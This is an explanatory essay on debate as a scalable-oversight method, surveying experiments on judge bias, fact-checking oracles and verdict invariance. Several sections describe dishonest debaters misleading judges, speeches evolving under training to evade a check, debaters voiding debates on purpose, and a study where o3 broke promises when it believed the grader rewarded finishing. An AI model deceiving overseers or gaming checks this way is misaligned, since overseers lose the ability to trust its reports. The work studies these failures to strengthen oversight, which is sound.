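An assigned debater may not be giving the judge any assurance, just as a barrister can argue for a client without personally vouching for the client's innocence. Even a real assurance may add little. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Evelyn overhears your friend tell you that the shop is open, and she seems to have as good a reason to believe it as you do, though your friend was assuring only you. An overseer reading what a debater wrote to a judge is in Evelyn's position. Moran himself allows that background conditions determine whether an assurance gives someone a good reason to believe a claim, so the judge still has to ask whether the debater is honest and well informed.

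Reliabilists judge testimony by how reliably the speaker produces true statements and the hearer filters out false ones. In one of Sanford Goldberg's examples, Wilma's truthful friend Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he makes it up and happens to be right. Wilma seems to gain knowledge only in the first version, although she notices no difference. This view suits an overseer, who can measure reliability over many debates even if no judge could detect it in one. But a debater that defends the wrong answer half the time is, by design, only 50% reliable on its main claim.

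### What a debater's bare word is worth

By Bayes' rule, the evidential value of a debater's word depends on how much more likely the debater is to say "the tests passed" when they did than when they didn't. If the debater would say so in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's confidence should not change.

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the debater is honest and reports test results truthfully whichever side it is on, and a 60% chance that it reports a pass whatever the results. It is then certain to report a pass if the tests passed and 60% likely to do so if they failed. A reported pass is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the tests passed, so it should raise her confidence that they passed from 50% to 62.5%. To reach 80%, she would have to be 75% sure that the debater was honest.

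A judge has much more reason to believe a debater's statement when it hurts the debater's own side. Suppose a defender admits 30% of real test failures and mistakenly reports a failure for 1% of tests that passed. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which is enough to raise a judge's confidence that a test failed from 50% to 97%. A debater could exploit this by conceding small faults to seem honest, so the judge should believe the admission but not give the debater's other statements the same trust.

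The side a model defends can also be evidence if the model chose it, as in the open consultancy that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran, but not if the side was assigned at random. If a model picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, its choice can justify 80% confidence in that answer before the judge has read any argument.

### When a debater defends what it believes

A model's choice of side is good evidence only if the model isn't trying to please the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using four models and 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

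Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge. The researchers had written a description of the judge that conflicted with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty before retribution read that the judge was vengeful. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. They switched much less often when they had no description of the judge.

The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their beliefs and sometimes arguing against them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and not to play the person in the description. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. If that held generally, sincere debaters would have an advantage, as the case for debate requires.

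However, the advantage may have come from the judge. Depending on the protocol, it picked the same side of a given question about 78% to 86% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, arguments for those beliefs would have won more often even if sincerity did not improve them.

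The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat was not told what the writer believed. It rated the arguments against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant, and judged that they tended to offer more evidence and attack the other side more. An overseer who rewarded clarity and evidence might therefore reward insincere arguments.

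Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of belief is fairly weak and that they used no human judges. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment also couldn't test whether a model's beliefs tend to be true, and a debater can sincerely believe that a patch is safe when it isn't.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. For most people, "the allocator reuses this block before the second thread releases it" is esoteric, while "the test log contains the word 'failed'" is exoteric.

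An argument can justify a novice's belief directly, if she has good reason to accept its premises and to think that they support the conclusion. Informal logicians apply this standard to arguments, but a novice usually can't meet it when the premises are esoteric. An argument can also justify her belief indirectly, through what it shows about the person making it. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never responds to those answers. The novice can't tell if the answers are correct, but she can infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

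Quick, smooth replies are another possible sign of expertise, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people will pay a lot for a convincing one, as in adversarial courts. Training a debater on verdicts also rewards a convincing demeanour. Goldman wants the novice to look for superior argument rather than debating skill, but a judge who can't assess the replies may be unable to tell the two apart.

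Michael and colleagues removed one such cue from their experiment. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. Seeing the delay would have helped her spot the dishonest debater without making her any better at weighing the arguments.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help a novice to choose. The table compares them with what a debate judge usually has.

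| Source | How it helps a novice | What a debate judge has |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She can check some premises and see who answers objections | A full transcript, written to persuade her |
| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts are unlikely to make the same mistake | Usually nothing, or other models that may share the debaters' mistakes |
| Ratings and credentials | People who know the field have assessed the experts | Test scores, which are the same for both sides if they are copies of one model |
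| Interests and biases | She can prefer the expert with less reason to mislead | Two debaters with equal and opposite reasons to persuade her |
| Track record | Past answers have turned out right or wrong | Nothing, unless the overseer keeps records of past claims |

Interests are often the easiest of these to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference gives a reader a reason to prefer a nonprofit's study to a drug company's, but a debate judge can't choose between debaters this way because both gain equally from winning. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, considers what people should do when every expert available to them may be biased or have interests that conflict with theirs, which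 is the position a debate judge is in by design.

### Counting experts and keeping records

Asking more models helps only if they don't simply repeat each other's mistakes. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. When two experts agree, the strength of their combined evidence is the first expert's ratio multiplied by

(chance that the second agrees if the first is right) / (chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong).

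Suppose a reviewing model approves 80% of safe patches and 20% of unsafe ones. Its approval is four times as likely if a patch is safe, so it should raise a judge's confidence that the patch is safe from 50% to 80%. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, its approval multiplies the odds by four again, and she should reach 94%. If the second reviewer is a copy that always agrees with the first, its approval adds no evidence, and she should stay at 80%. If it agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its approval multiplies the odds by 1.5, and she should reach 86%.

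Goldman compares experts who copy each other to a guru's followers, who add nothing to the guru's own opinion however many of them there are. Even a follower who sometimes disagrees adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree with the guru's mistakes as with the guru's correct beliefs. An overseer can measure this in AI models by counting how often a second model repeats the first one's errors on questions with known answers.

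Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now (an esoteric statement) can later become one that anyone can check (an exoteric statement). Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning astronomy, that this person must know something other people don't.

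A debater's record of wins is not a good reason to take its word, since it can win while defending wrong answers. The overseer could instead check a random sample of its factual claims about past patches. If all 59 claims in a sample are true, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty such claims are false. But this is weak evidence about claims that nobody can check, which are the ones a dishonest debater would choose to lie about.

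*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It agrees with him that novices are unlikely to settle a technical question for themselves, but it also proposes giving up the problem of choosing between rival experts.

### Quotations that a judge can rely on

Designers of debate protocols have tried to reduce how much judges must take on trust. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, so that judges could rarely guess an answer from general knowledge. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability for an answer was between 45% and 55%. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of highlighted quotation, so the two debaters together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round.

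A debater who says that a character confessed, without quoting the text, might say so even if the character hadn't. A verified quotation, which the AI debaters in Khan and colleagues' study could also use, removes doubt about the wording. Judges still had to trust the debaters about much of the context, such as whether the character was joking, unless the opponent quoted the lines that settled the question.

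Verified quotations alone don't explain why human debates did better than human consultancies. Consultants could use them too, and debates used only 61% as much quoted evidence as consultancies did. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving, or that better instructions might have brought out those skills. Judges also had to give the debaters time to use their evidence. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could challenge her final reasoning.

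These judges couldn't read the story, so a debater could turn a fact they couldn't check (esoteric, in Goldman's terms) into one they could (exoteric) just by quoting the text. Quotations do little for judges who can already see everything, and debate hardly helped such judges in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' experiments. If a judge has all of the patch's code but can't understand it, a debater might instead give her an input that makes the program crash, which she can try for herself.

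### When a few fact checks make verdicts worse

Giving a judge a way to check claims doesn't always help. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, with three debates per question. The debaters could read a page-long description of the continent, but the judge couldn't. The judge could ask another copy of the model, called the oracle, whether the description supported a claim. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates the dishonest side won.

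| Questions allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made about 30 mistakes in 318 debates when it could ask two questions, compared with 6 when it could ask none. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the oracle rejected a correct or nearly correct claim by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened because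 the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the oracle's confirmation as support for that debater's whole case.

These models are fairly weak by current standards, and a better oracle would prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes. Yet this judge was right 98% of the time when it could check nothing, so it must have relied on how the two sides argued or on which answer sounded more plausible. That is close to what Goldman calls indirect justification, and in this experiment it worked better than a few fact checks.

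A judge can avoid the first mistake by accounting for the oracle's error rate. Suppose she is 98% confident in an answer, and an oracle that is right 90% of the time rejects a claim that would be true only if that answer were correct. Her odds should fall from 49:1 to 49:9, or 84% confidence, so she should keep her verdict. To avoid the second mistake, she should ask before each check whether the claim would be true under both answers. If it would, confirming it should not change her confidence.

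## Testing whether judgments follow the evidence or the presentation

An overseer can learn a lot about a judge, without knowing why she believed a debater, by changing one feature of a debate and seeing whether the verdict changes. A judge is sensitive if she favours a claim more when it is true than when it is false. She is invariant if she reaches the same verdict when the wording, length or order of the speeches changes but the evidence does not. Sensitivity resembles Gorin's idea of influence that tracks reasons, but has no condition about intent.

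### Two measurements

For a judge who accepts or rejects claims, sensitivity is

P(accept | true) − P(accept | false),

which is the share of true claims she accepts minus the share of false claims she accepts. If she approves 80% of safe patches and 30% of unsafe ones, her sensitivity is 50 percentage points. If she states probabilities instead, the overseer can subtract her average probability for false claims from her average for true ones.

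To test invariance, the overseer restyles one side's speeches without changing their evidence, and measures

P(accept | restyled) − P(accept | original).

This presentation shift should be zero.

A judge can pass either test and fail the other. A judge who approves every patch has a presentation shift of zero, but also a sensitivity of zero. Now suppose technical padding raises a judge's approval rate from 80% to 90% for safe patches and from 30% to 40% for unsafe ones. Her sensitivity is still 50 points, but the padding leads her to approve ten more of every hundred unsafe patches.

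A judge's sensitivity after a debate may also reflect what she knew beforehand, so researchers compare her answers after the debate with her answers before it or, like Kenton and colleagues, with those of unaided judges. Both comparisons require the overseer to know the right answers. Testing invariance doesn't, so an overseer can also do it on questions nobody can answer yet.

### Detective debates in four styles

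In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's verdicts are invariant. They took four short detective stories with known culprits and had AI debaters argue two sides, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. Each side gave three speeches: an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones.

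For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, 68 debates in all. They altered a debate by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. They rewrote the speeches accusing the culprit in half of the altered debates and those accusing the innocent suspect in the other half, so that they could see whether a style won votes regardless of which side was right.

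Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the altered one would win about 59% of the time.

| Change to one side's speeches | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: rearranging earlier information so that first impressions count for more | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
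| Fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Professional-sounding jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. The interval for each of the four changes includes zero, and the study found no evidence that the changes differ in strength. The results therefore do not show that length has a larger effect than jargon, or that jargon on its own has any effect.

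The researchers also screened the altered debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if the change moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of changes selected for their influence on AI judges, and ordinary jargon or wordiness might move people less. This selection is somewhat realistic for oversight, because training on verdicts also reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

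Two features of the design probably made the altered speeches more effective than they would be in a live debate. The other side's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The longer speeches also added a supporting reason. Some of the 11.1-point shift could therefore be a proper response to a better case, although the added reason came from the same story.

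Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side's speeches had been altered, and only 11% identified the type of change. The 88 people who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them discount it. But they were asked after giving their verdicts, so people who had already decided against a side may instead have been more willing to call it biased.

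Participants could also explain their decisions, and 242 did. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but they haven't tested whether doing so would improve verdicts.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of verdicts whether it was right or wrong. Participants also chose the altered side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

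However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story. The culprit's accuser opened in two of the stories and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other two, so the 63% and 41% figures come from different pairs of stories. If the innocent suspects happened to look guiltier in the second pair, judges would have done worse there whoever spoke first. Four stories are too few to tell whether the speaking order or the stories themselves caused the difference.

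A better test runs every debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with AI judges. Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, had both debaters write each round at the same time. They then made a second version of each debate with the arguments swapped, giving 200 debates on 100 questions. They avoided turn-taking because an earlier study found it could favour the second speaker. The direction of the order effect may therefore depend on the judge and the format, and an overseer can't correct for it without measuring it.

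Swapping the speaking order gives neither side an advantage on average, but an individual verdict can still depend on who went first. With an AI judge, the overseer can run both versions and treat the question as undecided if the verdicts differ.

### A lower bar for every answer

When a presentation changes a judge's verdicts, it may have made her worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only more willing to accept any answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in 14 AI models that can read images, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". There was no opponent, so the task was closer to consultancy than to debate.

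The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and the researchers changed only the explanation that came with each. Another model wrote the explanations, most of them 80 to 100 words long. The table shows average rejection rates.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
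| Argument using a persuasion technique | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

An explanation raised the models' acceptance of a proposed answer only if it supported that answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The last two rows show that the presence of text alone did not have this effect.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, describes this pattern with two numbers. Suppose each answer seems more or less correct to the judge, and she accepts it if it seems correct enough to pass some threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average than wrong ones, but her impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The second number, c, is how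 far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means she accepts even some answers that seem slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

If W is the share of wrong answers she rejects and R is the share of right answers she rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1.

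Without explanations, W is 42.4% and R is 23.3%, which gives z-values of −0.192 and −0.729, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, W is 29.7% and R is 12.6%, which gives z-values of −0.533 and −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The threshold drops considerably, while discriminability barely changes. Averaging the changes for each model gives nearly the same result. On average, c falls by 0.39 and d′ rises by 0.04, a rise that could easily be chance.

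The simple sensitivity formula gives 19.1 points without explanations and 17.1 with them. The result falls slightly because the formula depends on the threshold as well as on how well the judge can tell the answers apart. If the bell curves are a fair description, d′ is the better measure when the threshold moves.

Overall accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem. It fell only from 58.3% to about 56.6%, because the models also accepted more right answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, plain justifications lead the models to accept about 11 more of the right ones and 13 more of the wrong ones. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does compared with the good a right one does. If it does nine times as much, as in the earlier patch example, the extra harm is more than ten times the extra benefit.

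A lower threshold is easier to correct than poor discriminability, because the overseer can require more before accepting an answer, for instance by counting only "definitely correct" ratings. But the correction has to suit the judge. Instructions to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0.

Explanations also affected some models more than others. Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average among the eight open models. Among the six proprietary models, it fell for four and rose for two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Stronger judges may therefore be less vulnerable, but scalable oversight has to work when the judge is the weaker party.

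The judges could also be misled on subjects they knew. On 70 easy questions, they gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers presented without an explanation, but 77% of the same answers when a persuasive argument was included.

A general readiness to accept answers might matter less in a debate, because the judge can't accept both sides' answers. If both sides give equally plausible explanations, the effects could cancel, but they would not if one explanation were more plausible for reasons unrelated to its truth. Cai and colleagues did not test judges with two opposing explanations.

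### Why a rhetoric filter would miss the problem

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that removing manipulative-sounding arguments would do little to protect judges. The researchers had a model rewrite explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, time pressure and threats. Three AI models then rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 5, and agreed closely about which techniques were the most rhetorical.

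Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had zero correlation with how much each technique lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered rejection by 15.2 points. A technique that only packed in information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. Plain justifications, which the raters found less rhetorical than any of the techniques, lowered it by 12.7.

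A filter that blocked every explanation with a high rating would therefore have left most of the error. The judges seem to have responded to the coherent case for the proposed answer that all these versions shared. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that people's changes of mind did not consistently follow the number of manipulative cues.

The zero correlation is limited evidence because the techniques varied little. Their average ratings ran only from about 1.8 to 3.0, and each lowered rejection by between 9 and 15 points. The correlation also compares averages for whole techniques, so an unusually manipulative speech might still do more damage than most. Threats may be worth banning for other reasons. But an overseer who finds no rhetoric in a speech has learned very little about whether it will mislead the judge.

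### Changes of mind in both directions

A protocol that raises accuracy by seven percentage points may have corrected seven judges in a hundred and misled none, or corrected 27 and misled 20. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record each judge's answer before and after the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy using 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing cloth masks with surgical masks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and the consultant and could cite scientific sources. Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

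Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and tested both people and AI models. The following numbers are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

| Judges and protocol | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| People, consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
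| People, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People, consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

In both studies, judges corrected their mistakes about as often in consultancy as in debate, but consultancy also led many of them to give up right answers. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges from a persuasive case for the wrong side. Consultancy still made judges more confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in debate, although their accuracy did not improve.

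Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers in debate about as often as people did. Its accuracy fell because it started with many right answers to lose and corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones. That correction rate is uncertain because it is based on only 28 answers.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% among its judges with false beliefs. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so these results may partly measure how the models resolved that conflict.

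In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as the human participants, 69.8% against 70.1%. It reached 78.5% when it took on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. An overseer therefore can't assume that a debate format that helps human judges will help a particular AI model, or the reverse.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned more from a debate than which answer to pick. Some participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners really flew should also be more likely to believe that one crashed on a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second after it. The difference could be due to chance, but the test is useful because a judge who was merely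 impressed by the winning speech would have no reason to do better on the second question.

### Scoring the debater instead of the judge

Judges' accuracy depends partly on how often the AI system chooses to argue for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the extreme example of a judge that always believes the answer the system picks. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the right answer over 90% of the time. The judge would be right just as often without providing any oversight.

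They propose measuring how much better the AI system scores when it argues for the truth. Their agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities need not add up to one because they come from separate conversations. For the judge who always believes the system, both are one and the difference is zero.

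Rahman and colleagues' consultancies show why this is useful. By their figures, judges agreed with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 21 percentage points. In debates, judges sided with the correct debater 70% of the time and the incorrect one 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. If the consultant had been right in 90% of cases instead of about half, and judges had responded as before, their accuracy would have risen from 60% to about 79%, but the gap would still have been 21 points.

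In a small experiment with 100 mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate produced a larger agent score difference than the other protocols they tried. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards.

The agent score difference shows whether a protocol rewards choosing the true side, but it can miss rewards for style. If padding raises the judge's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.88 and 0.66, the difference remains 0.29. A debater assigned to either side would still gain by padding its speeches, and the overseer needs an invariance test to detect this.

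### When better wording should persuade

One objection to the invariance test is that presentation can legitimately change a judge's mind. Suppose the patch's opponent mentions the failed test in the middle of a long paragraph, and the judge overlooks it. If the opponent moves it to the first sentence, the judge notices it and lowers her confidence in the patch. The evidence is the same in both versions, so she fails the invariance test, even though the second version helped her judge correctly.

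To tell whether a change in style clarifies arguments or merely influences the judge, the overseer can apply it to arguments for both right and wrong answers on questions with known answers. Suppose a clearer layout raises the share of safe patches a judge approves from 70% to 85% and lowers the share of unsafe ones from 50% to 40%. Her sensitivity, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 20 points to 45, so the layout is helping her use the evidence. If padding instead raises both rates by ten points, the gap stays the same and the padding has only made her easier to persuade.

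Explanations may have helped GPT-5.6 Luna judge answers more accurately. With plain justifications, it rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), and its d′ rose by 0.50. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with generic text, so the content of the explanations may account for less than half of the improvement.

Someone also has to decide whether two versions of a speech contain the same evidence. This can be difficult because a technical term may be padding in one speech but the most precise description available in another. The overseer could have a person or a model list the factual claims in each version and compare the lists, which should usually be much easier than deciding which debater is right. The overseer can estimate the error rate of this comparison by deliberately adding or removing claims and counting how many changes it finds.

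Even with a perfect comparison, invariance doesn't establish that the judge is right. If the patch's defender leaves out a failed test, every rewording of its speech will leave it out too, and the judge can reach the same wrong verdict each time.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Sensitivity is harder to establish on questions without known answers, where it matters most. The overseer has to measure it on questions with known answers and assume that the judge behaves similarly on the rest.

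Some evidence suggests that weaknesses carry over between tasks. When Cai and colleagues repeated their experiment with new images and a different model writing the explanations, plain justifications lowered rejection of wrong answers by 15.5 points, compared with 12.7 in the main set. Models that had been more affected the first time tended to be more affected again (rank correlation 0.77). But GPT-5.6 Luna, which had resisted plausible explanations in the main set, was vulnerable to them in the new one. A judge that does well on one set of questions may therefore do badly on the next. The experiments also used only questions with known answers.

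Harder questions could also change the debaters' behaviour. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that such experiments simulate dishonesty by instructing a model to argue for a false answer. A system that misled judges without being told to might do it differently. Kenton and colleagues add that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has reached a stable outcome, so accuracy with untrained debaters is a proxy for the accuracy that matters to an overseer.

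As a precaution, an overseer can test judges on questions of increasing difficulty. If sensitivity falls steadily as the questions get harder, the overseer has a reason not to trust verdicts on even harder questions. The overseer can also calculate sensitivity on questions whose answers become known later, since some of them had no known answer when the judge decided them.

Testing also takes many judgments. With 369 people, Liu and colleagues could measure the combined effect of their four changes only to within about six points, and the effect of each change to within about 11. Such tests can show an overseer how often similar speeches sway similar judges, but not whether jargon swayed one person's verdict on one patch.

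## What happens when debaters are trained against a check

An overseer measures a check's error rate on the arguments debaters write at the time. Rewarding debaters for passing the check changes which arguments they write, so the measured rate may soon stop applying.

### How a 90% check can fall to zero

Suppose a debater defends software patches, and half its speeches are sound and half are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad speeches, which then earn nothing, and never flags a sound one. Out of 100 speeches, 50 are sound, 45 are bad and caught, and 5 are bad and missed. The judge accepts 50% of the sound speeches and 80% of the missed bad ones, because a debater that ignores the evidence can write whatever sounds best. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each kind of speech in proportion to its average reward.

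| Rounds of training | Sound | Bad and caught | Bad and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

After one round, the check seems to have worked, since the share of bad speeches has fallen from 50% to 14%. But the ratio of missed bad speeches to sound ones grows by a factor of 1.6 every round. By the tenth round, nearly every speech is bad and the check flags none of them. It would still catch 90% of the original collection of bad speeches, so the overseer has to retest it on what the debater writes now.

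The result depends on how persuasive the speeches the check misses are. If the judge accepted only 40% of them, their share would shrink with each round, and the check would have a lasting benefit. An opponent can help by exposing bad arguments that the check misses.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found this effect on ten programming problems. To imitate training, they had a model write up to 20 solutions and kept the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this raised the model's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect. Also selecting the critic's best messages gave only small gains, which could be due to chance.

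### Reward, filter or audit

An overseer can make the check part of the reward, for instance by subtracting points for each flag. Debaters then learn to avoid whatever the check catches, and nobody has to read every debate. But this exposes the check directly to the process in the table. The penalty can also be too small. If padding raises a debater's expected reward by 0.2 and a flag lowers it by 0.1, the debater gains by padding even when the check catches it every time. And if the check wrongly flags honest warnings, debaters learn to stop giving them.

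A filter instead voids any debate that fails the check, so a flagged speech can't win and the overseer never acts on the verdict. However, a debater that expects to lose may want the debate voided. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used, a debater whose answer the judge considers 20% likely gets −2.32. If a voided debate counts as undecided, with a score of −1, that debater gains 1.32 by breaking a rule on purpose. Scoring the debate as a loss for the offender removes this incentive, but then every false flag gives the opponent a win. Filtering also doesn't stop the process in the table if the overseer trains on the debates that pass, because those debates include the bad speeches that the check missed.

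An audit keeps the check out of training. The overseer applies it to a sample of debates and uses the result only to decide whether to trust the debater or stop the run. Since the debater isn't rewarded for passing, the check's error rate should be more stable than if the check were used in training. But an audit does not prevent bad behavior by itself, and repeated use weakens it. Suppose a badly behaved debater has a 10% chance of passing. If the overseer discards each debater that fails and trains again, the chance that at least one passes over 20 bad runs is 88%.

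An audit also assumes that debaters behave the same way whether or not they expect a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then did a coding task that made them choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work.

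The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The trend varied between tasks, and safety training might have changed it.

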